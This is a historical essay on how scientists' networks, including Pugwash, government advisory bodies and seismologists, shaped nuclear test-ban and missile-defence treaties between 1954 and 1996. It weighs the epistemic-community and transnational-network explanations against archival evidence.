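# Scientists' networks and nuclear test bans: what they changed, and whether AI researchers could do the same

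## Nuclear test limits and the scientists around them, 1954 to 1996

From the mid-1950s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated on and off over whether to stop nuclear test explosions. They agreed on a partial ban in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union added a cap on the size of underground tests in 1974, and in 1996 a much larger group of states produced a ban on all nuclear explosions, which has still not entered into force. Scientists contributed to all of these efforts. They measured the radioactivity that tests left behind, designed systems for detecting violations, advised their leaders, and met counterparts from the other bloc at unofficial conferences while the official talks stalled.

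### Why states test, and what fallout is

For most of this period, only a test explosion could confirm that a new nuclear weapon design worked and show how large its yield was (the energy it released, given in kilotons or megatons of TNT). Los Alamos National Laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, described field tests as a last check on reliability that exposed faults calculation and laboratory work had missed. It also wanted to know whether safety features were adequate and whether American weapons would survive a nuclear attack. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, quote a former director of the laboratory, Donald Kerr, who called testing "a process intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems". If he was right, a test ban would also slow the development of new weapons, which is largely why supporters wanted one and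 why the weapons laboratories mostly opposed it.

Fallout, the radioactive debris that an open-air explosion throws up and the wind carries off, made nuclear testing a public matter. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in the scientists' contacts of the 1980s, distinguishes two kinds in *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024). Local fallout comes down near the explosion and can quickly give people dangerous doses. Global fallout rises into the stratosphere and comes down slowly over the whole world, as roughly half the radioactivity from the biggest Soviet and American tests did. It included strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 30 years and is absorbed by the body much as calcium is. Volunteers in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth and found easily measurable amounts of strontium-90 in them.

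The American Bravo test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific made this clear in 1954. It had a yield of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the wind blew in a direction nobody had predicted. Fallout reached the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, where many of the children later developed thyroid tumours. The American authorities managed to keep that quiet, but they could not conceal what happened to the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*, which sailed home with a crew suffering from radiation sickness, one of whom died. Testing continued, and Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. Scientists disagreed bitterly about how much harm the thin global fallout did.

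### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A nuclear test in the air is hard to hide. It sends out sound waves and a pulse of radio waves that distant instruments pick up, and its debris drifts across borders, where anyone with a suitable aircraft can collect it. Underwater tests are almost as hard to hide, because sound carries well through water. But if a device is buried deep enough, the rock traps the debris and only a tremor reaches the outside world. The United States first contained a test this way on 19 September 1957 with RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada.

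Seismologists watching for such a tremor have two jobs. The first is detection, or noticing that something happened. The fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, travels through the deep Earth much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record when it arrives, seismologists can work out where it started. This is laborious because, by Richards and Zavales's estimate, about ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable in size to RAINIER's, so an analyst must first sort out which signals at which stations belong to the same event.

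The second job is to identify the event as an explosion or an earthquake. In the late 1950s experts accepted only one test for this, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should first jerk upward at every distant station. An earthquake is a slip between two blocks of rock, so the first movement should be downward at some stations. But the first movement is small, and background noise easily hides it. Ruling out a downward movement also takes several stations in different directions from the event. Western experts pointed out that a host country could make an upward movement look like a downward one by switching a few wires in its own instruments. It therefore mattered a great deal who would run the control posts, the staffed monitoring stations that every early plan relied on.

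Judging the size of an explosion is a further problem. Seismologists measure the tremor by its seismic magnitude, a logarithmic scale, and then convert magnitude (*m*) into yield (*Y*, in kilotons). The conversion depends on the rock. Richards and Zavales give two formulas that seismologists worked out decades later, using logarithms to base ten:

- for the Nevada Test Site, *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
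- for the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A tremor of magnitude 4.75 therefore corresponds to an explosion of roughly 10 kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5 in Kazakhstan. Nobody knew this in 1958, when the experts who first debated how to police a ban had data from only one contained underground explosion. Seismology was then a small field, and its paper records rarely left the institutions that owned them. It improved fast once governments paid for it. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had asked of them in 1963.

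### Why inspection became the main quarrel

Any seismic network detects some events that might be either earthquakes or explosions. The obvious remedy is an on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the location. The United States and Britain wanted the right to such inspections because they feared that the Soviet Union, a far more closed society, could test in secret and gain an advantage while they complied with a ban. The Soviet Union objected that foreign inspectors travelling around its territory would be spies.

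Both fears had some basis. Burr and Montford find that American policy on inspection rested partly on Eisenhower's hope of opening Soviet society to "qualified observers", which had little to do with seismology. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Secrecy mattered more to the weaker side, so applying the same inspection rule to both countries would have hurt the Soviet Union more. The two governments argued over who could order an inspection and then over how many there should be. In 1961 the Americans wanted twenty a year in the Soviet Union and the Soviets offered three.

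No measurement could have settled that number. A seismologist can estimate how many small events a given network will fail to identify, but whether a government should accept that many depends on a judgement about how likely the other side is to cheat, what it would gain, and what the alternative is. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, thought the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one; the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considering the same instruments, disagreed. Richards and Zavales see a lasting flaw in the debate, in that governments asked technical experts to answer political questions. This practice also gave scientists influence, because a president who asked them whether a monitoring system was good enough was giving them part of the decision.

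### The main dates

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1954 | The United States explodes Bravo at Bikini on 28 February, Greenwich time. |
| 1958–61 | All three nuclear powers suspend tests from November 1958. The Soviet Union resumes in September 1961 and the United States follows within weeks. |
| 1963 | On 5 August the three powers sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. |
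| 1974 | On 3 July the United States and the Soviet Union sign the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. |
| 1985–86 | Mikhail Gorbachev halts Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The Reagan administration declines to join him. |
| 1992 | The US Congress passes a law imposing a moratorium on American tests. |
| 1996 | The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opens for signature. |

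The United States signed the 1974 treaty, but the Senate did not consent to ratification until 25 September 1990, as van der Vink and Paine record. The United States and the Soviet Union considered themselves bound by the treaty's limit in the meantime. In 1999 the Senate rejected the 1996 treaty, which the United States had also signed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

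The 1963 treaty, often called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, did little to slow the arms race. It ended atmospheric testing by its three signatories, which was a real gain for public health, but testing moved underground. Richards and Zavales count over 1,500 underground tests by all countries in the following three decades, about one a week, and conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' weapons development. Anyone who credits scientists with the treaty therefore needs to specify which of these results they mean.

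### The American and Soviet institutions

In the United States, nuclear weapons research was run by the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946. Its laboratories at Los Alamos and at Livermore in California designed the weapons. The Commission was also the government's main voice on whether tests were dangerous, which was an awkward role for the agency developing the weapons. Lewis Strauss, its chairman for much of the 1950s, strongly favoured testing and played down fallout, while Edward Teller of Livermore became the best-known scientific opponent of a ban. Eisenhower was personally interested in stopping tests, but Burr and Montford describe him as reluctant to go against the Commission, and for several years the issue made little progress. The Commission's outlook depended on who ran it, and in 1961 Kennedy appointed as chairman the chemist Glenn Seaborg,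 who was more willing to consider a ban.

The Soviet launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 led Eisenhower to set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in November, under James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Many of its members disliked the open-ended testing that the Commission and the Defense Department wanted, so the president could now hear two technical opinions on a test ban. The most prominent of these members was Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb and so could not easily be dismissed as ignorant of weapons.

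The Soviet Academy of Sciences was the country's leading scientific institution, and in the 1950s the Communist Party relied on it to rebuild contacts with foreign scientists. Its vice-president Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and Party member since 1932, carried messages between the Academy and the Party leadership and sometimes reported directly to Khrushchev. A later vice-president, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, advised Gorbachev on arms control. Both men had little freedom to contradict their government in public, but they could get proposals to its leaders.

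### The Pugwash Conferences

The Pugwash conferences, the best-known meeting place for the two sides, grew out of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. It warned that hydrogen bombs endangered the human race and called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Einstein had endorsed it shortly before he died. Russell first planned to hold the meeting in India, but the Suez crisis prevented this, and Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, offered to pay for a meeting at his estate in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

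The first Pugwash conference took place in July 1957. Twenty-two people attended, according to Kraft and Sachse (2020) in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. The *Statement of International Meeting* (1957), which Thinkers Lodge has published, lists twenty signatories from ten countries, including six from the United States and three from the Soviet Union. Most were physicists, but the American geneticist Hermann Muller also signed. Russell did not attend but sent a recorded message, according to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*.

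In the organisation that followed, a small Continuing Committee invited scientists personally, often on a member's recommendation. The secretary-general was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime bomb project on grounds of conscience. By 1967, about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference. Members had to speak as individuals and represent no government, a rule that British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* still states.

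The rule was largely a fiction for the Soviet members. Fabian Lüscher's study of the Soviet group's records, in the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse, shows that the Party's top leadership approved the 1957 delegation. It consisted of Topchiev, two other scientists from the Academy, and Vladimir Pavlichenko, who was officially a translator but was watching the meeting for the KGB. The delegates received written directives before each of the next three conferences. The directives for the second conference, in the spring of 1958, ran to twelve pages and told them to rally the other scientists behind a test ban, which was Soviet policy at the time.

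The conferences also carried ideas from American scientists to the Soviet leadership. At the same conference in Quebec, the American physicist Leo Szilard, speaking as a private citizen, suggested unofficial talks on disarmament between small groups of scientists from the two countries. Topchiev took the idea home, won over the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and put it to Khrushchev in June 1958, only weeks after the conference. The Party leadership agreed within the month, though the talks did not take place that year. Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist who attended the conferences, thought the Soviet delegates were useful precisely because they were so close to power.

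Western members had more freedom, but not as much as the rule implied. During the 1960 presidential campaign, the Americans were so afraid of looking like communist sympathisers that several withdrew from a conference in Moscow. The organisers postponed it until after the election, and Sachse traces the working principle that Pugwash meetings should be "private, but not secret" to this episode. By 1962 the British Foreign Office was trying to influence who went and what they said. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019), by Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, the historian John Krige doubts that the well-connected Westerners were independent at all. He argues that nobody had to brief Jerome Wiesner, the MIT engineer who became Kennedy's science adviser, because Wiesner would voice official Washington's views unprompted.

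Krige's point makes influence difficult to trace. If a Soviet academician and a presidential adviser agree over dinner and their governments sign a treaty three years later, the scientists may have influenced the governments, or they may have been repeating what the governments already thought. Lodovica Clavarino, reviewing the same group of histories, calls the effect of Pugwash on states' nuclear policies probably the hardest thing about it to assess. The influence of the advisory committees and the fallout researchers is hard to assess for the same reason. Did these scientists change what governments agreed to? If so, did they do it through advice to their own leaders, through colleagues on the other side, or through a public they had helped to alarm?

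## The view that experts supplied the ideas behind arms control

One view is that scientists mattered most before negotiations began, because they told leaders what there was to negotiate. The political scientist Peter Haas set out the standard version of this argument in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Emanuel Adler applied it to nuclear weapons in the same issue.

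### Haas's definition and mechanism

Haas thought that states often do not know what they want on technical subjects, and he objected to his colleagues' habit of assuming that they do and only have to work out how to get it. A president who does not know what a weapon or a pollutant will do cannot easily say whether a treaty on it would serve his country.

An epistemic community, in Haas's definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share four things:

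1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces a problem and what a given policy would do to it;
3. standards of validity, meaning agreed ways of deciding which claims in their field are sound;
4. a policy project, to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists, share a discipline or meet formally. Most groups of experts still do not meet the definition. Haas calls economists a profession because they share methods but not values, though Keynesians might qualify as an epistemic community. Lobbies have values and a policy aim, but their commitment does not depend on a causal belief. Haas suggests that if new evidence undermined the causal beliefs of an epistemic community, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas a lobby would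 carry on.

The causal chain starts when a crisis, a failed policy or an unfamiliar technology leaves leaders unsure where their options lead. Their routines stop working, and they may not know which position would win them allies. So they turn to specialists, who supply data, explain what causes what and rule out some options as unworkable. In doing so, the specialists may change what a leader takes the national interest to be. Some of them then gain posts in advisory bodies, agencies and international secretariats, where their view can outlast the crisis that brought them in. Policies converge if this happens in several countries at once, or if one government that has accepted the experts' view persuades another.

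Haas qualifies this view considerably. He accepts that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame later, and that the balance of power between states limits how far any expert group gets its way. His argument requires experts to agree, but not to be right, and he notes that when they split into camps, politics tends to settle the issue. Expert consensus also doesn't always lead to cooperation. On international commodity agreements, experts concluded that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed.

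### Adler's four steps to the 1972 treaty

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, started from the fact that nobody had ever fought a war between two nuclear powers. Leaders' expectations about such a war, and about attempts to prevent it, therefore rested on theories and abstract models. Adler puts the word "scientific" in quotation marks when he describes these theories, which is reasonable because nobody could test them by experiment.

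The people who developed these ideas were American. Some were physicists who had worked on weapons. Others were economists and mathematicians, many of them connected with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. They argued with one another at a joint Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control and at a summer study in 1960. Several had direct access to the White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose first members included Bethe, Wiesner and Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory. Adler follows their ideas through four steps, which he models loosely on evolution.

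The first is innovation. Earlier plans had aimed to abolish nuclear weapons or hand them over to an international authority, as the United States proposed in 1946. The new theorists assumed the weapons would remain and asked which arrangements of them made war less likely. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter had studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles. The economist Thomas Schelling and others generalised the problem. Neither side gains much by striking first if the other's forces can survive the attack, but when forces are vulnerable, both sides have a reason to fire early in a crisis. Each country is therefore safer when its enemy's missiles are secure as well as its own, which gives two hostile governments something to negotiate about.

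The same reasoning counted against missile defence. If the United States could shield its cities from missiles, the Soviet Union would fear losing its ability to retaliate and would build more missiles to get through. Both countries would spend a great deal and be no safer. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote that most senior officers found such theories "odd", since they seemed to imply that America should perhaps leave Soviet forces untargeted and its own cities undefended. The ideas still found many readers. The journal *Daedalus* devoted its autumn 1960 issue to arms control, and an enlarged edition sold out a printing of 20,000 copies.

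In the next stage, selection, politicians decide which ideas to adopt. Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser and in 1961 created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. His defense secretary, McNamara, came to describe the arms race as "an action-reaction phenomenon", which summarises the theorists' argument. But selection was slow and contested. The Johnson administration approved a missile defence called Sentinel, with seventeen planned sites, and the Nixon administration redesigned it to protect missile silos and Washington. Scientists testified against missile defence before Congress. Herman Kahn, a strategist who contributed to the main book in favour of missile defence, complained that about ninety per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence opposed it.

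The ideas then had to reach Moscow, the step Adler calls diffusion. Two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, early in 1964. A smaller Soviet–American study group began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years. The evidence that these meetings changed Soviet minds is suggestive at best. RAND analysts reported in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners had no apparent interest in the technical approach to arms control, and another writer Adler cites noticed some change after the Cuban missile crisis. But the crisis itself might have changed their outlook, without any influence from American theorists.

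The last step is retention. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two missile-defence sites, which turned an academic theory into a legal obligation. Adler and Haas (1992) argue in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, their conclusion to the special issue, that experts' influence lasts mainly through the institutions they help to create. That influence does not always last. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis that applies the theory of epistemic communities to American–Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, describes a network of scientists and strategists who supported promising programmes, many of which eventually faltered.

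### What a theory of interests would miss

A sceptic can reply that governments sign arms treaties when it suits them and that experts merely supply the vocabulary. Adler himself offers some support for this objection in a note listing other reasons the Soviet leaders had for signing, none of which required knowing Schelling's work: they thought the Americans were well ahead in the technological race, missiles with several warheads were on the way, and they wanted to lock in parity, strengthen détente and save money.

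The theory better explains the content of the treaty. In 1972 both superpowers agreed to leave nearly all of their cities undefended against missiles, whereas a government pursuing its security in the obvious way would want to protect its cities and would offer to give up something else. It is hard to see why anyone would consider that a gain without first accepting the argument that defences provoke the other side. A sceptic could reply that missile defences of the time were expensive and might not have worked, so neither side gave up much, but somebody had to persuade the politicians of that too.

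If Haas is right, policy should change when experts reach a new consensus or leaders start listening to them, even if the balance of power stays the same. Governments that consult these experts should behave differently from similar governments that do not. Cooperation should sometimes outlast the distribution of power that favoured it. The experts' advice should also withstand pressure from their employers. Haas gives the example of corporate atmospheric scientists who stuck to their findings on the ozone layer despite their company's immediate economic needs.

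To test these claims, Haas would have a researcher identify the members of a community, establish their beliefs from early publications and testimony, trace what they did, and look for credible alternative outcomes that their influence prevented. He also wants comparisons with countries where the community was inactive and with the years before and after it was active. It would count heavily against his claims if archives showed that leaders had settled on a policy before the experts advised it, or if governments without such advisers wanted the same terms for their own reasons. Experts who changed their conclusions to suit a new patron would be a lobby by his definition.

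Wiesner's career gives the theory some support on this last point. In the early 1950s the government recruited twenty or more MIT physicists to study continental air defence, and their report concluded that the country could and should defend itself against Soviet bombers. Wiesner, also of MIT, later ran the staff of the Gaither study, a 1957 review of American defences. He wrote that its findings convinced him it was "not really feasible to protect the American people" in a global nuclear war, and he became a prominent opponent of missile defence. By his own account, written afterwards, he changed the policy he supported because his causal beliefs had changed.

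The weak point in this view is still that presidents choose their advisers. Kennedy may have appointed arms controllers because he already wanted to negotiate. In that case the records would show experts advising and a president agreeing, just as they would if the experts had persuaded him. Adler's evidence is better for tracing where the options came from than for explaining why leaders adopted them.

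### From missile defence to test bans

Many of the people Adler describes also worked on the test ban, but his sequence, in which experts' ideas came first and government policy followed, fits the ban poorly. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who dated the invention of modern arms control theory to 1958–60. The Soviet delegates to the Pugwash conference of spring 1958 already had orders to rally support for a test ban, and all three nuclear powers stopped testing that November. So the Soviet government did not need an idea from the Harvard–MIT seminar to favour a ban.

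A test ban does not follow from the theory of stable deterrence as limits on missile defence do, because it leaves missiles already in their silos as vulnerable as they were. Many of the reasons for wanting a ban were much simpler, above all the wish to keep radioactive fallout out of milk. Scientists mattered here because strontium-90 is invisible and had to be measured, but the knowledge involved was medical and chemical, and strategists had no special expertise in it.

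Haas's mechanism looks more promising on verification. Leaders in 1958 did not know whether instruments could distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and they could not have worked it out for themselves. Seismologists, unlike nuclear strategists, could also record events and test their predictions against them. If experts supplied an idea that changed the test-ban negotiations, it was probably about monitoring. Evidence of this would be a proposal that no diplomat could have drafted alone and that then changed what a government was willing to accept.

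### How much must the experts agree?

Adler admits that the community he describes was "an aggregation of several factions" with common ground against shared rivals. Some of its scientists still favoured disarmament and supported arms control only as a temporary measure. Its economists treated nuclear strategy as a formal problem, with a detachment that appalled some critics. The community's opponents included both people who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won and campaigners for abolition or world government.

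This is awkward for Haas, whose first criterion for an epistemic community is shared values. If he applies it strictly, Adler's group does not qualify, and the theory loses its main case in nuclear arms control. If he loosens it to include any alliance with common enemies, then whichever experts end up on the winning side can be called an epistemic community after the fact, and no evidence could count against the theory.

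A middle position seems defensible, in which the experts must have agreed, before governments acted, on the causal claim that supports the policy and on what would show it to be false, but may differ about the ultimate goal. Haas roughly supports this when he suggests identifying members by checking whether their models contain the same key variables and equations. By this standard the opponents of missile defence qualify, because physicists and strategists alike held that defences would provoke a larger offence. The American scientists who advised on the test ban do not qualify as a single group, because they disagreed about whether a cheat could hide a test and how much a hidden test would matter. Some of them may still have formed a community, but a rival body of experts had equally good credentials, and Haas expects politics to decide in that situation.

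Later scholars have criticised the concept and also applied it more widely. Mai'a Davis Cross (2013), in *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later*, complained that the approach had become "somewhat marginalised". Cross wrote that researchers had mostly produced single case studies of scientists, so many readers wrongly assumed that only scientists could form such communities. The reliance on single cases is the more serious problem for anyone studying causes, because Haas's own tests require comparison. According to *Bureaucratic and Market Sources of Epistemic Authority* (2023), other critics have faulted the framework for describing events instead of explaining them. The range of cases has meanwhile grown, and Espino (2026), in *The politics of epistemic communities in international agreements*, traces the concept's spread from quantitative science to qualitative expertise.

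The definition can still exclude some groups of experts. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities* (2015), Cross examined the European Defence Agency and the EU's intelligence analysis centre and concluded that neither was an epistemic community, although high-level security experts staffed both. Adler has also revised his own position. *Epistemic Communities of Practice* (2022) calls the original programme pioneering but incomplete, because it concentrated on how experts frame issues and persuade officials and neglected what they do in practice. Focusing on practice might ease the problem of factions, since people who disagree about disarmament can still run a seismic station together. But it also moves away from shared beliefs, which gave Haas's theory its most precise predictions.

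Ahmadzai objects in *The Challenges of Epistemic Communities in Shaping Policy* that government by expert elites can feed the populist rejection of expertise it is supposed to overcome. The theorists Adler describes mostly avoided this problem because they needed to convince only a few officials, at least until missile defence became a public controversy.

Geography may also matter. Research on these communities has found Europe especially favourable to them, and Cross points to its shared democratic values, supranational institutions and continuing integration. The United States and the Soviet Union shared none of these. Adler argued that a community could still form in one country, and that its government could carry the ideas abroad. Matthew Evangelista, writing about the same period, gives Soviet scientists a much larger role and puts more weight on contacts between the two sides.

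## The view that contacts across borders gave scientists influence

Leaders usually hear several ideas from experts, and most are not adopted. Risse-Kappen, in *Ideas do not float freely* (1994), complained that research on epistemic communities had not explained why governments take up some ideas and ignore others. He argued that experts need access to people with power, and that the way a country is governed determines who gets it. Evangelista, in *The paradox of state strength* (1995), gave much the same explanation for Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence.

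On this view, a contested idea can become policy if its author has access to the leader, and an idea that the whole field accepts can fail for lack of a sponsor. Experts therefore do not have to agree among themselves, as they do in Haas's account. In Adler's account, American theorists persuaded Washington, which then took their ideas to Moscow. Evangelista thinks Soviet scientists also picked up ideas directly from Western colleagues and took them to their own leaders. Such contacts form a transnational network if they are regular and at least one party does not act for a government.

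### How a country's politics decides who is heard

Both men use the term "domestic structure" for how centralised a state is and how open its leaders are to outside advice. Risse-Kappen also includes political culture, the values that most people in a country take for granted. He argues that people promoting an idea from abroad need a way into the political system and then allies inside it who can win the argument.

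His main example is "common security", the idea that neither bloc could be safe unless the other felt safe too. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, brought it to the Palme Commission, an international panel named after the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. The commission published the idea in a 1982 report. Its Soviet member was Georgii Arbatov, who ran Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and later advised Gorbachev. In February 1986, less than four years after the report, Gorbachev told a Party congress that security between the superpowers "can only be mutual". The idea took about ten years to gain acceptance in West German politics, where parties, churches and trade unions all had to be persuaded, and it remained a minority view in Washington.

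Gorbachev may have borrowed Western language to dignify a policy he wanted for other reasons, and Risse-Kappen concedes that nobody can separate the two. Still, the difference in speed would have surprised earlier scholars. In the 1970s, theorists of transnational relations expected private contacts to matter mainly in democracies and outside security policy. By that reasoning, the Soviet Union was one of the least likely places to find such influence, as Evangelista acknowledges in a chapter based on the same research, *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995).

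He argues that the centralised Soviet state was in one respect easier to influence. Few outsiders could reach a Soviet leader, but once the leader accepted a proposal, no independent legislature or lobby could stop it. American scientists could get a hearing in Congress fairly easily, but so could their opponents.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a Soviet scientist has one chance in ten of getting a proposal to the leader, who accepts half of what he hears. One proposal in twenty then becomes policy. Suppose an American scientist always gets a hearing, but the president, the Senate, the military and the weapons laboratories must all agree, and each independently does so half the time. One proposal in sixteen then becomes policy, so the two systems are about equally hard to influence. If each country instead has a leader who always listens and agrees, every Soviet proposal becomes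 policy, but only one American proposal in eight does, because the Senate, the military and the laboratories must still agree.

If this is right, the same proposal should fare quite differently in Washington and Moscow. In Washington it should surface early, in hearings and newspapers, and then stall or be weakened as opponents organise. In Moscow it should have no visible effect for long stretches and then be accepted suddenly, usually after a new leader arrives or an adviser gains the leader's confidence. Soviet agencies should then carry it out even if they dislike it. The prediction about Washington fits what happened in 1986. After scientists had set up monitoring stations near both countries' test sites, the House of Representatives voted for a one-year moratorium, but the Reagan administration and its allies in Congress blocked it.

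The Soviet government already officially favoured a test ban by early 1958, so the theory should be judged on what Soviet leaders resisted, above all foreign monitoring on Soviet soil. It should also be judged on proposals that scientists put to both governments at once, such as the sealed, unstaffed seismic stations ("black boxes") of 1962.

### What happened when the Soviet system opened up

The best test of the argument is the period after 1989, when the Soviet Union gained contested elections and a freer press. Reform-minded scientists could now speak freely, but so could generals and weapons designers. Military officers in the new parliament defended continued testing for as long as the Americans refused a mutual ban, and American supporters of missile defence began finding partners in Moscow. Evangelista concludes that the scientists' networks became freer to promote their policies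 but less able to get them adopted, which is the paradox his title refers to.

This comparison holds the country and many of the people constant, unlike most studies of expert influence. But much else changed in those years, including the collapse of the Soviet economy and then of the state. Openness also helped some opponents of testing. A mass movement in Kazakhstan campaigned against the Semipalatinsk test site, which Brezhnev would hardly have allowed, and by April 1990 the Soviet government had plans to close the site.

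The American case fits the theory poorly. Evangelista gives von Hippel and two colleagues from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, much of the credit for President Clinton's reversal of his predecessors' policy. He observes that their influence grew as that of their Russian counterparts declined. American institutions were no more centralised in 1993 than in 1986, but the president had changed. Evangelista allows for this by adding "windows of opportunity" to his account. That is sensible, but such windows are easy to identify once a proposal has succeeded. The idea is useful only if one can recognise them beforehand, for instance when a new leader takes office without firm views.

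### Three strategies, and the conditions that help them

Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, sorts what these networks did into three strategies. In one, scientists from both sides worked out joint proposals and took them home to their governments.

Another strategy was to aim at the other side's public or legislature. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists recommended this to his hosts in Moscow in April 1985. The Soviet line was that disarmament would be impossible if Reagan went ahead with his missile defence programme, known as Star Wars. Stone told them that if both countries were already cutting their offensive missiles, "there would be no political support for Star Wars" in the United States. He was advising Soviet officials and scientists on how to weaken an American programme through American politics, which helps explain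 why hawks disliked such meetings. The strategy was also lopsided, because until the late 1980s Americans had no Soviet electorate or independent parliament to appeal to.

Campaigners used the remaining strategy, direct action, more than scientists did. In 1971 Greenpeace set out by boat for the American test site at Amchitka, Alaska, but turned back before arriving. In 1982 it took its protest to Leningrad.

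Evangelista lists several other conditions that affected cooperation:

- parity, or roughly equal nuclear strength;
- the cost of the arms race and the memory of the Second World War, which counted mainly on the Soviet side;
- popular activism, mainly in the United States;
- the prestige that gave Soviet scientists privileged access to their leaders, while American scientists competed with other groups;
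- linkage, where a quarrel over something else spoils cooperation on weapons.

Parity fits the missile treaties of 1972 but fits the 1963 test ban badly, because the Soviet Union was then well behind and Khrushchev knew it. The evidence for linkage is better, and linkage disrupted the scientists' own meetings as well as official talks. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Czechoslovak Pugwash group begged the organisation's leaders not to discuss it at a meeting in 1969. According to Krige, in the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, the leaders refused and the group's participation came to a bitter end. Human rights caused similar trouble. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982 to criticise Soviet science diplomacy and the limits of the conferences themselves. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that his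 second letter never reached the meeting he wrote it for.

The five conditions are all plausible, but with domestic structure, three strategies and the windows added, there are too many variables for only a handful of test-ban episodes. Almost any outcome can be made to fit, so the case for influence has to rest on documents.

### What the Moscow archives contain

Risse-Kappen found that contacts between Western arms controllers and Soviet policy institutes had almost no effect on Soviet foreign policy before Gorbachev. But Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), used Russian archives and interviews to argue that scientists had mattered since Khrushchev's time. He concluded, more cautiously than some of his admirers suggest, that the networks at times played a crucial part in tipping Soviet leaders towards a moderate response when a harder one was available. Even Abrams (2001), in an enthusiastic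 review of the book in *Physics Today*, credits the networks with Gorbachev's positions only "at least in part".

The Central Committee's files show how one scientist's proposal reached the top of the Communist Party. On 5 January 1960, with the official test-ban talks stuck on technical questions, Rotblat wrote privately from London to Topchiev, proposing a Pugwash meeting in Geneva to help resolve them. On 26 January the president of the Soviet Academy and a colleague, E. K. Fedorov, proposed to the Central Committee that it send a delegation. The Committee's Secretariat had the matter on its agenda on 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat wrote. The files also show that the Academy could not send its scientists to Geneva on its own authority.

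The document that makes the largest claim dates from September 1972. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report to the Academy's Presidium on the movement's first fifteen years. He wrote that governments had examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out treaties. As Evangelista reports it, he named six:

- the Partial Test Ban Treaty;
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons;
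- the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor;
- the Biological Weapons Convention;
- the ABM Treaty;
- SALT I, the first agreement limiting long-range missiles.

Evangelista himself says, in the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, that Millionshchikov's report sought to justify continued government support. Millionshchikov was defending his budget in the autumn of 1972, a few months after the two missile agreements, and had a strong motive to link his organisation to them. But he left the Antarctic Treaty, the Moscow–Washington hot line and the Outer Space Treaty out of his claims, and his readers were senior academicians who would have known about some of these negotiations at first hand.

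Even if the report is accurate, it proves less than the list suggests, because diplomats can use a proposal in drafting a treaty they would have signed anyway. Better evidence would be a Soviet negotiating paper containing a Pugwash formula that Soviet diplomats had previously rejected. Millionshchikov also made a more modest claim, that the meetings brought together people who knew the problems well and "who can unofficially inform" the government bodies dealing with them. That claim is easier to believe and fits the letters of 1960.

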